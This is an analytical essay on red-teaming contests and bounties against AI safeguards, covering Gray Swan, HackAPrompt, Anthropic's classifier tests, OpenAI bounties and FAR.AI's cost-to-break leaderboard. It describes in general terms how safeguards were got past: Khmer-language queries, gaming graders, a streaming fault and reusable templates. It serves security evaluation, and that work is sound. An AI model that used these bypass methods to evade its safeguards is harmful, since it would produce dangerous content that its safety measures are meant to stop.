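The same approach may still work on newer models. In a 2026 public challenge in Singapore, testers needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get a model to reveal protected information in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately, according to the regulator IMDA (2026). This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a volunteer who speaks the right language can sometimes find in seconds a weakness that a skilled English speaker has to work to find. DEF CON's judges had ruled out this kind of search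 in 2024 by requiring submissions in English, because they had trouble grading replies in Japanese and Korean.

Agent Breaker's volunteers, by contrast, produced enough data to compare models. Bazinska and colleagues ran the 210 best attacks against 34 models and found that most resisted better when they worked through a problem before answering. Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones. No single player could have shown either result. The researchers also offered the affected developers a chance to fix their models before the data came out.

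The researchers found that newer models generally resisted the attacks better than their predecessors, and warned that crowdsourcing could reach its limits once AI systems become powerful enough. A leaderboard was enough to get volunteers to produce thousands of successful attacks on seven models that are now more than a year old. The same 205 attempts per person would probably produce far fewer against the best models of late 2026.

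## What cash prizes drew on well-defended models

Few of the models in those volunteer events would count as well defended today. Anthropic has run two tests on a much harder target, offering cash from the start in the first and adding it partway through the second.

In both tests, the target was a version of Claude protected by constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that screen each question and check each answer as Claude writes it. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and forbid. Testers had to find a universal jailbreak.

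### The invited test

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their experience, ethics and availability. Most had tried jailbreaking before, and some were full-time bug hunters. They had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

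Anthropic rewarded partial success, offering up to $15,000 per report depending on how many of the ten questions the model had answered. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model typically gave. For most of the test, people could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

Nobody got all ten answers. Testers filed 113 reports, and 85 remained after Anthropic removed those that were invalid, off topic or superseded. Nine reports contained more than six answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained more than five answers, and no tester got more than six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys.

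More than half of the people invited did little or nothing, even though Anthropic had screened them for available time and offered up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

The active testers worked much longer than the typical volunteer in a free game. To estimate their hours, Sharma and colleagues divided the test into blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each person had sent a query. They set the block length so that the totals matched the hours 69 testers had reported in a survey. They estimated a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic advertised is the bottom of that range. The central estimate averages about 26 hours per active tester, though people may have exaggerated their reported hours.

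Some of that work went into beating the scoring system. In most of the best reports, testers either replaced a forbidden question with a milder one that had an overlapping answer, or got the model to write so much that the answer gained points for its length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the testers had attacked the grading, which was the weakest part of the setup, rather than the classifiers.

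The payment rule also gave testers no reason to seek more than half the detail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might have found more powerful attacks "given sufficient incentives". One report seemed to have won, but it relied on a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a short while after a classifier had flagged it. The fault was worth finding, but it was not what the prize was for.

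### The public demo

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, gives the results of the second test. Anthropic opened the test to the public on 3 February 2025, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. It offered no prize until 5 February, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

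Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. The first was Valen Tagliabue, the HackAPrompt winner who is now a professional red teamer. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, entering as a team, won the prize for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered a third entrant's jailbreak borderline universal, because it needed changes for some questions and included parts of the answer to the last one. Anthropic then gave the two entrants who had won neither prize $25,000 between them, which brought the total to $55,000.

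| | Invited test | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| People counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | About 3,700 |
| Hours per person counted | About 26 | About 11 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Cleared every question | Nobody | Four entrants |
| Total paid for attacks | About $92,000 | $55,000 |
| Paid per estimated hour | About $19 | About $15 |

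The two participant counts measure different things. Anthropic wrote that 339 "jailbreakers" had attempted the demo, but its chart of results shows that 339 users passed the first level. The figure therefore seems to leave out everyone who tried that level but never passed it. If so, the demo attracted more than 339 people, and they were less successful on average than the count suggests. In the invited test, by contrast, someone could count as active without getting a single answer.

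On average, both tests paid much less than a skilled security worker could earn elsewhere. Under the effort condition set out earlier, someone who could make $100 an hour would have needed about $80 an hour in enjoyment and reputation to make up the difference. Some testers may have had lower-paid alternatives, and others probably overestimated their chances of winning. In the demo, nearly everyone earned nothing. Testers can therefore put thousands of hours into a hard target when cash prizes are offered, even if the prizes don't cover the market price of that work.

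### Whether the prize caused the breaks

All four successes against the demo came on or after the day Anthropic announced the cash prize, but this pattern would often occur even if the prize had no effect. The prize was on offer for five of the seven days, so if each success had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of all four coming in those five days would be (5/7)⁴, or 26%.

If success had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four coming on the last two would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. Success therefore probably became more likely as the week went on. The prize could be one reason, because it gave people stuck on level six or seven an incentive to continue.

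Another possible explanation for the delay is that eight hard questions take time. An entrant who needed 40 hours and could spare seven a day would have finished on the sixth day with or without a prize. A small part of the delay may also have come from the automated grader, which refused to grade about 10% of the submissions on question four, although most people got around this by running it again.

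Entrants also learned as they went, and the grader showed them immediately whether an answer had passed. What they learned stayed useful all week because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged so that people could look for weaknesses in one fixed system. In real use, Anthropic could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses those people had found.

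The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of the prize. News of a $20,000 reward may have brought in skilled people who had not heard of the demo, and some of them may have come for the attention. A well-publicised contest without cash might have had some of the same effect.

Comparing the demo with the invited test doesn't settle the question either. The largest prizes were similar, and the invited test had more hours of work but no winner, but the systems differed. The classifiers in the invited test would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. By the time of the demo, Anthropic had built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more than Claude without classifiers. The demo probably used something close to that version, since both focused on chemical weapons. A less strict system, two fewer questions and instant grading could each have made the demo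 easier.

Daily figures for effort would help, but Anthropic published only totals. The 3,700 hours could have been spread evenly, at about 530 a day, or could have risen from 200 a day for the first two days to 660 a day for the other five. A rise would suggest that the prize had drawn in more work, particularly as interest in a new demo would normally fade after the launch. An even spread would suggest that it had not, unless the prize had stopped a decline.

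It would be even more useful to know when the four successful entrants started, how far each had got by 5 February, and how their hours changed afterwards. The prize probably made little difference to when they finished if all four began on the first day and worked steadily, but a large difference if two joined on the third day. With so few winners, Anthropic could ask them, though people who have won money may not know whether they would have continued without it.

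The extra $25,000 could not have motivated the two entrants who received it, because Anthropic decided to pay it after they had succeeded. It might still affect later contests, because people who expect an organiser to reward good work that narrowly misses a prize have less reason to worry about coming second.

Anthropic has continued to use outside testers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank red teamers working through HackerOne for testing a later version, along with the British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI. Staff at the government institutes are presumably salaried, so their work doesn't depend on a prize.

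### What prize money bought in the large contests

HackAPrompt's first contest, in 2023, drew more than 600,000 prompts with a modest prize fund of $37,500, though its models would now be easy to break. Gray Swan held its first contest in September and October 2024, followed by the two larger ones described earlier. The table compares these contests with Anthropic's demo.

| Contest | Prizes | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Successes | Prize money per attempt | Prize money per success |
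|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | $37,500 | – | Over 600,000 | – | – | $0.06 | – |
| Gray Swan, 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | 100,000 | 158 | – | $0.40 | – |
| Gray Swan, agents, 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | 1,800,000 | About 900 | 62,000 | $0.10 | $2.77 |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 8,648 | $0.15 | $4.63 |
| Anthropic's demo, 2025 | $55,000 | 339 | Over 300,000 | About 900 | 4 | $0.18 | $13,750 |

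The cost per attempt stayed between 6 and 40 cents, while the cost per success ranged from under $3 to almost $14,000. Organisers count attempts differently, so small differences in cost per attempt mean little. To succeed in the demo, participants had to clear eight questions on a heavily guarded model, while in the other two contests they had to make one agent misbehave once. The cost per success depends heavily on what the organiser asks for, so a low figure doesn't show that a contest was efficient.

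The two contests on agents can be compared more closely because both offered an average of $86 per person. The 2025 contest had about four times as much prize money as the later prompt-injection contest, and about four times as many people. Entrants averaged about 30 attempts a day in the 2025 contest and between 28 and 42 in the prompt-injection contest, depending on whether the published count covers the full three weeks or only the main two.

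The similarity between the two contests would make sense if a bigger prize pool attracted more people until the average share was no more attractive than in a smaller contest. Each person would then have about the same reason to work. But two contests with different tasks and models can't establish a rule, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

Averages also obscure how unevenly participants contributed. Dziemian and colleagues report that the top 50 participants in the prompt-injection contest accounted for about 88% of the activity. That works out to roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414. At the pace of Anthropic's demo, about 80 chats an hour, 4,800 attempts would take some 60 hours.

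That is serious effort, and the contest got it from about 50 people. If they had shared the $40,000 equally, each would have received $800, or about $13 an hour. The hourly figure is rough, because pasting the same text into many chats is much faster than writing each attack from scratch, but it is close to the figures for Anthropic's tests. In all three cases, a small group worked hard for average pay too low to attract a well-paid engineer who cared only about money.

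### Easy breaks and hard ones

Paying the same amount for every break favours work on weak models. In the prompt-injection contest, a break took about 12 attempts on the weakest model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 200 on the strongest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If the organisers had paid $4.63 per break, each attempt would have earned an average of 39 cents on the weakest model and about 2 cents on the strongest.

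The strong model drew 12,000 attempts, compared with 19,600 for the weak one. Gray Swan hid the models' names and gave each person a different default model, which may have narrowed the gap. People could still tell after a few refusals that a target was hard, and move on.

Attacks that broke well-defended models were more useful to developers because they were more likely to work on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, and they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same tendency in the 2025 contest. An organiser who pays the same for every break therefore gives the people producing the most useful attacks the smallest reward for their effort.

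Even with cash on offer, entrants got Opus, the best-defended model, to produce only 13 of 37 target behaviours. They got Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce all 37. In the 2025 contest, entrants had succeeded on every behaviour with every model.

More money might have produced more breaks. On each model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the contest ended before people ran out of attacks that worked. But some sudden jumps in successes came when somebody found a template that worked widely and people began to reuse it. Dziemian and colleagues identified five such templates, and a single person supplied all the examples of each of the first four.

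Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack. A developer that buys successful attacks in bulk as training data could therefore end up with a less secure model.

The researchers kept 4,700 of the 2025 contest's 62,000 successful attacks for a benchmark, or about $37 of prize money per attack kept. They first applied a stricter judge, then took at most five attacks for each pairing of a model and a behaviour. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, the maximum was 4,840, so almost every pairing supplied five. The 57,000 attacks they left out were not necessarily bad, because the cap excluded any beyond five per pairing.

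For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues held a contest with $20,000 in prizes. The more than 500 entrants collectively beat every defence they faced, including many that had stopped almost every attack in published tests. The result shows how weak those tests were, but without an unpaid group for comparison, it doesn't show that the entrants needed the prize money.

### The contests of late 2026

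Gray Swan's October 2026 contest should reveal more about the effect of a large prize pool, but no results appear to be public yet. It offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, more than seven times the prize money of the earlier contest on the same kind of attack. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes the pool as the largest ever. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection paid for it, according to Kahn.

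When the results come, a simple comparison with the earlier contest will be misleading. The models are a year newer, the scenarios are different, and setting up an attack takes more expertise. If breaks become rarer despite the extra money, stronger models would be the obvious explanation. Dziemian and colleagues plan to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, which keeps the contests relevant but makes them harder to compare. Gray Swan could solve this by keeping one old model and a few old scenarios in every contest. If a larger prize pool produced new kinds of attack on that unchanged target, better models could not explain them, though testers' greater experience might.

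Gray Swan has published some figures from its next contest, *Hazard Hunt*, which ran from 16 to 27 November. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 0.3% of attempts succeeded on the hardest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% on the easiest. Other figures that appear to describe the same contest give 4,508 participants, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 breaks.

Only 1,179 of those participants, about a quarter, broke anything. If Gray Swan had counted people the way Anthropic seems to have in its demo, it would have reported 1,179 red teamers and left out the other 3,329. If the figures do belong to this contest, it had more than twice as many participants as the 2025 contest. That fits Kahn's report that the community has not shrunk, and it is compatible with Fredrikson's view that fewer of its members can break the best models.

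Gray Swan has run 19 contests since September 2024, with prizes totaling more than $1 million. The company has also used the contests to find people to hire, so their results will not show everything they achieved.

### OpenAI's larger rewards

In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. The total was about nine times what Anthropic had paid for its demo, but the target was not well defended in the same way. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the classifiers and monitoring for suspicious users that a company can use on its own servers.

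The challenge provides limited evidence about effort because testers could make as many attempts as they liked on their own machines, and OpenAI had no way to count them. A panel of judges awarded the prizes for finding new problems rather than for the number of breaks. The challenge also combined a large prize fund, expert judges and an unusual degree of access, so the outcome can't show which of them mattered most.

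OpenAI's biology bounty has a better-defended target. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was doubling the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and turning the temporary programme into a permanent private one. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The higher reward covered GPT-5.5, which remained in the programme until 27 July, and the newer GPT-5.6.

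A tester who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and got only money from the work could justify spending up to 250 hours per success for a $25,000 reward, or 500 hours for $50,000. Because of the non-disclosure agreement, a winner may get less public credit than in Anthropic's demo. Participants in that demo spent about 3,700 hours combined to produce one clear universal jailbreak. If a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's models took as many hours, $50,000 would pay less than $14 an hour on average, although an exceptional tester could expect to need far fewer hours than the crowd.

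OpenAI's announcement gives no results and doesn't explain why the prize increased. Perhaps nobody had won and OpenAI wanted people to try harder, or somebody had won and OpenAI expected the next jailbreak to be more difficult. It may also have wanted to make up for the loss of publicity in a private programme, or to match what testers could earn elsewhere.

As with Anthropic's demo, a win after the increase would be hard to attribute to the higher reward. Testers had already spent time on GPT-5.5 when the reward doubled, and OpenAI's earlier applicants did not have to reapply, so some could build on months of work. In the 18 days before GPT-5.5 left the programme, someone working full time could have put in about 100 more hours, which is a short trial of a reward that is supposed to justify 500. On GPT-5.6, any effect of the higher reward is hard to separate from the effect of a different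 model.

OpenAI is well placed to run a proper test because it knows who has applied and chooses whom to accept. It could randomly assign half of its new testers an offer of $25,000 and the other half $50,000 for the same jailbreak on the same model. It would have to keep the groups from comparing offers, and some testers would think this unfair if they found out.

Even then, OpenAI would learn little from counting winners. Suppose each group had 200 people and the higher reward doubled each tester's chance of success from 1% to 2%. OpenAI would expect two winners in one group and four in the other, a gap that often arises by chance. It would learn more from the hours people worked and how many of the five biosafety questions they got the model to answer, because nearly everyone who took part would contribute to those figures.

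## What a failure to break a model shows when rewards are weak

If nobody wins OpenAI's $50,000 prize, it will be hard to tell whether the model was secure or the testers gave up. A working jailbreak would be a flaw whether its finder earned money, points or nothing, and OpenAI could confirm it by running it again. Finding no jailbreak is evidence of security only if a capable person would probably have found and reported any serious flaw, so rewards matter most when nobody finds anything.

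### How much a clean result should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *F* be the chance, before the event, that a model has a serious flaw, and let *r* be the chance that the event would reveal such a flaw if there were one. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a flaw is

*F*(1 − *r*) / [*F*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *F*)]

In a hypothetical example, 900 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. A contest with a 30% chance of revealing a flaw would expose 270 of the flawed models, and 630 of the 730 models with clean results (86%) would still be flawed. A contest with an 80% chance would expose 720, and 180 of the 280 models with clean results (64%) would still be flawed.

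| Chance that the event reveals a flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean result, starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 41% |
| 60% | 78% | 29% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% |
| 95% | 31% | 5% |

For an event to reveal a flaw, a capable person has to take part, work long enough to find it, and then report it. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 75% and 80%, *r* is 30%. A prize that made it certain that a capable person took part would double *r* to 60%, even if it changed nothing else. But as long as one finder in five would withhold the exploit, *r* can't exceed 80%, however hard people work. A clean result then couldn't lower the estimate from 90% to below 64%.

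Repeating a contest with weak rewards may add little evidence, because the same people may stay away every time. If each contest had a separate 30% chance of revealing the flaw, seven clean results in a row would lower the estimated probability that the flaw exists from 90% to 43%. But if there is a 50% chance that capable people never enter contests of this kind, and a 60% chance per contest that they find and report the flaw if they do enter, the first clean result lowers the estimate to 86% and seven lower it only to 82%. Further contests would hardly change it. An organiser in that position would learn more by changing the reward or inviting different people.

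### Measuring security by the price of a break

A developer could also ask how much a break would cost instead of whether one is possible. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed comparing software by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw. By this measure, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who wants money, unless the thief can reuse the attack on ten or more victims.

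Schechter thought companies could find this price by offering rewards. If a company pays $5,000 for a working exploit of a rival's product, the rival's cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same exploit for that price. To measure its own product, the company offers a fixed reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. If a $20,000 reward then goes unclaimed, Schechter argued, the cost to break is at least $20,000, because anyone who believed they could find a flaw for less would have done so. His early example was the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking its encryption keys.

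He also suggested starting with a small reward and raising it until someone claims it. In an example from *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004), a reward that starts at $100 reaches $436 after 14 days without a report. A tester who has found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but risks getting nothing if someone else reports the flaw first.

However, an unclaimed prize sets only a weak lower bound on the cost of breaking a model. Schechter assumes that capable people know about the offer, judge their chances correctly and are willing to risk working unpaid. Suppose a tester who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere has a 20% chance of breaking a model in 20 hours. The expected cost of a break is $10,000, so a $20,000 prize should be worth pursuing. But if the tester thinks the chance is only 5%, the attempt seems to offer an average of $1,000 for $2,000 of work. The tester doesn't try, and the prize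 goes unclaimed even though the expected cost of a break is half the prize.

Ozment acknowledged that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because testers also consider risk and the trouble of making a claim. They must learn how a product works before they can look for flaws, and they lose that time if they find none. He also warned that testers might agree to delay their reports until the price rose. Competition discourages this when there are many testers, but if only two people can break a model, neither has much reason to hurry.

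Reputation makes the price harder to interpret. Ozment recommended both paying testers and crediting them publicly, which probably attracts more people. In the effort condition, the offer is then worth *V* + *B*, and nobody knows the dollar value of *B*. A contest that offers only points therefore sets no dollar bound, even if hundreds of people try hard.

The upper bound has a similar problem, since it assumes that someone who sells a break to a company would sell it to a criminal for the same price. Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work in its demo. A criminal with no fame or good cause to offer would have needed about $370,000 to hire those testers at $100 an hour.

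Schechter's method also requires the developer to have fixed every known flaw. Rethink Priorities expected safety bounties for AI to be less successful than bug bounties for software, because flaws in AI systems are harder to fix quickly. The method can also be expensive, because a developer that advertises a $20,000 level of security has to pay $20,000 for each new flaw. Ozment pointed out that reports often surge after release, when customers start using the product in ways its testers hadn't anticipated. A single prize for the first universal jailbreak limits the bill, but once somebody wins it, the developer has no open offer from which to estimate the price of the next break.

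### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated the cost of breaking four leading models without offering anyone a prize (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It assembled 67 jailbreaking techniques, largely adapted from published research, code repositories and online communities, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer designed the other 500.

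The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They tested every attack on eight requests per area. If an attack worked on at least half of the eight in an area, they tested it on 24 more from that area, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72. This standard is easier than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which required answers to every question.

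| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Two models thus broke for less than $300 per jailbreak on average. In cyber alone, the average for Grok was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These averages divide what FAR.AI spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who wanted just one jailbreak and tested it on about 100 requests to confirm it was reliable. That cost was $102 to $206 per area for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Biology was the exception, because no attack there was universal on any of the four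 models.

The $14,000 figure comes from a standard way of interpreting a run of failures. If *n* randomly chosen attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in *n* attacks of that kind would work. After 1,000 failures, that means fewer than about 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would have to try more than about 333 on average to find one that worked. Combining this with the price of querying a model gives a minimum cost.

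This clean result is easier to interpret than one from a contest because FAR.AI knows exactly which attacks it tried, and none of them depended on a volunteer staying interested. But the $14,000 figure applies only to someone searching the same collection of attacks in the same way. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which human contestants use routinely, although they noted that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

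Claude Fable 5 shows why that matters. The jailbreak that apparently led to its suspension came to light only a month before FAR.AI tested the model. Anthropic may have fixed that weakness by July, the method may not have been universal by FAR.AI's definition, or FAR.AI may not have tried that kind of attack.

The dollar figures also leave out the wages of the people who built FAR.AI's software. The figures estimate what a break would cost somebody who already had that software, so they aren't comparable with a bounty that has to pay for a tester's time. The jailbreak count is probably too low, because the automated graders missed 24% of the successful attacks in a sample that people checked. But the researchers didn't test whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so some jailbreaks may have been less useful to an attacker than they appeared.

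Expertise made a large difference on the weak models. About 77% of the red teamer's attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. On the two strong models, the red teamer's attacks succeeded more often on average than the random ones, but none was universal. But the red teamer could only combine techniques from FAR.AI's list and had to spread the attacks evenly across 23 basic strategies. Someone free to invent a method and pursue it for a month might have done better.

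### What automation does to the cost of effort

FAR.AI's random search on Grok cost about $3,700, judging by the average of $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks. It involved at least 40,000 attempts, so each cost no more than about 9 cents. At the pace of Anthropic's demo, people would have needed about 500 hours to make that many attempts. Large contests have spent between 6 and 40 cents of prize money per attempt, and the organiser or a sponsor also has to run the models, so automation isn't always much cheaper than a crowd of enthusiasts. Its advantage is that the organiser can decide how many attempts to make, instead of offering a reward and hoping that enough people respond.

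AI agents can also reduce the work for a human tester. In the earlier example, a tester whose time was worth $100 an hour needed a $200,000 reward for a 40-hour attack with a 2% chance of success. Suppose an agent does most of the work for $100 in computing fees, leaving four hours for the tester. Each attempt then costs $500, and the required reward falls to $25,000, so a $50,000 prize that was too small before would be more than enough.

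A failure to break a model is more convincing when automated tools make each attempt take less effort, provided that testers can use them. Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest banned automation, which kept the competition fair but made it less like a real attack. Automation may also weaken the case for points, because people who happily volunteer their time may be less willing to pay for computing. An organiser that offers no cash prize may therefore still have to cover testers' costs.

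Agents' skill has grown quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI models could do apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and in 2025 began completing tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest simulated computer network by December 2026. AISI's own account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168. The test had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access, and breaking into a network isn't the same as getting past a model's safeguards. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on that network, so when the best available agent fails to break a model, that result can soon be out of date.

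Like a person, an agent can stop too early. Organisers usually limit how much text an agent can process in a test. AISI found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times more text than before on cybersecurity tasks, so tests run under the old limits now understate what the models can do. A developer that reports an agent's failure to break a model should therefore say how much text the agent was allowed to process.

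Human motivation is no longer the main limit on repeating known attacks. Gray Swan runs attacks from its contests against new models for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, so contestants don't have to repeat them by hand. In the tracker's November 2026 results, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse. If attempts were independent, about 50 would give an even chance of at least one break. Real attempts are often similar, so the number needed could be much higher, but each attempt costs only a few cents, so a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring.

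New kinds of attack are harder to find automatically by recombining old ones. Aisle's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that as AI tools make ordinary flaws cheap to find, the flaws those tools can't find remain expensive. Aisle has an interest in this claim because it sells a product that looks for such flaws, but the argument fits Google's decision to cut many Chrome rewards and keep a large one for the rarest exploits. If the same is true of AI models, organisers will need fewer people for routine attempts but will still have to motivate the few who can find something new, or direct an agent towards it.

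Too little time, computing power or review can also spoil a test. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said that developers now give them days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release, and that the computing costs of larger tests are becoming prohibitive. Prizes can't give testers more time, and reviewers' time is limited too, as the flood of AI-written bug reports showed. An event can therefore appear to have found no breaks when a report of a genuine one is still unread.

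### What to publish with a clean result

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting red-teaming exercises. In three of the six cases they examined, the organisers had not published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found. They suggest asking organisers about testers' incentives, expertise, time, computing resources and access to the model, and about any findings the organisers withhold. When testers fail to break a model, these details make up most of the evidence.

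| What to publish | Useful details | What could mislead readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The amount, what counted as a win, whether only the first winner got paid, and the date of any change | An organiser may have added a large prize just before the end |
| Active hours | The total, how the organiser estimated it, and the hours worked by the most active testers | A total of 4,000 hours could mean 100 people working for a week or 4,000 people trying for an hour |
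| Testers' skill | How many active testers had previously broken a similar model, and their languages and specialist knowledge | A crowd of thousands may include nobody able to break this model |
| Attempts | The number of distinct attempts on each target, and any limits on automation or computing | Testers may have made most attempts on easier targets or copied them from one another |
| Reporting terms | How long testers had to keep a finding secret, and whether they could eventually publish it | Someone may have found a flaw and decided not to report it |

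Organisers should describe the active testers, not everyone who signed up, and report how close the best attempt came. In Anthropic's invited test, for instance, no report contained more than five of the ten answers in as much detail as an unguarded model gave. That is more informative than saying nobody won. Rethink Priorities recommended announcing a disclosure policy before a bounty opens. This would help testers decide whether to take part and make it harder for a developer to run several contests and publicise only those in which nobody broke the model.

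Even with all these details, readers would have to guess *r*. An organiser could test its contest by including a model that its own staff already know how to break, without telling testers which one it is. If nobody broke that model either, a clean result on the new one would mean little. If several people broke it within days and then spent weeks failing on the new model, the clean result would be much more convincing, though the new model's flaws could still be harder to find than the known one.
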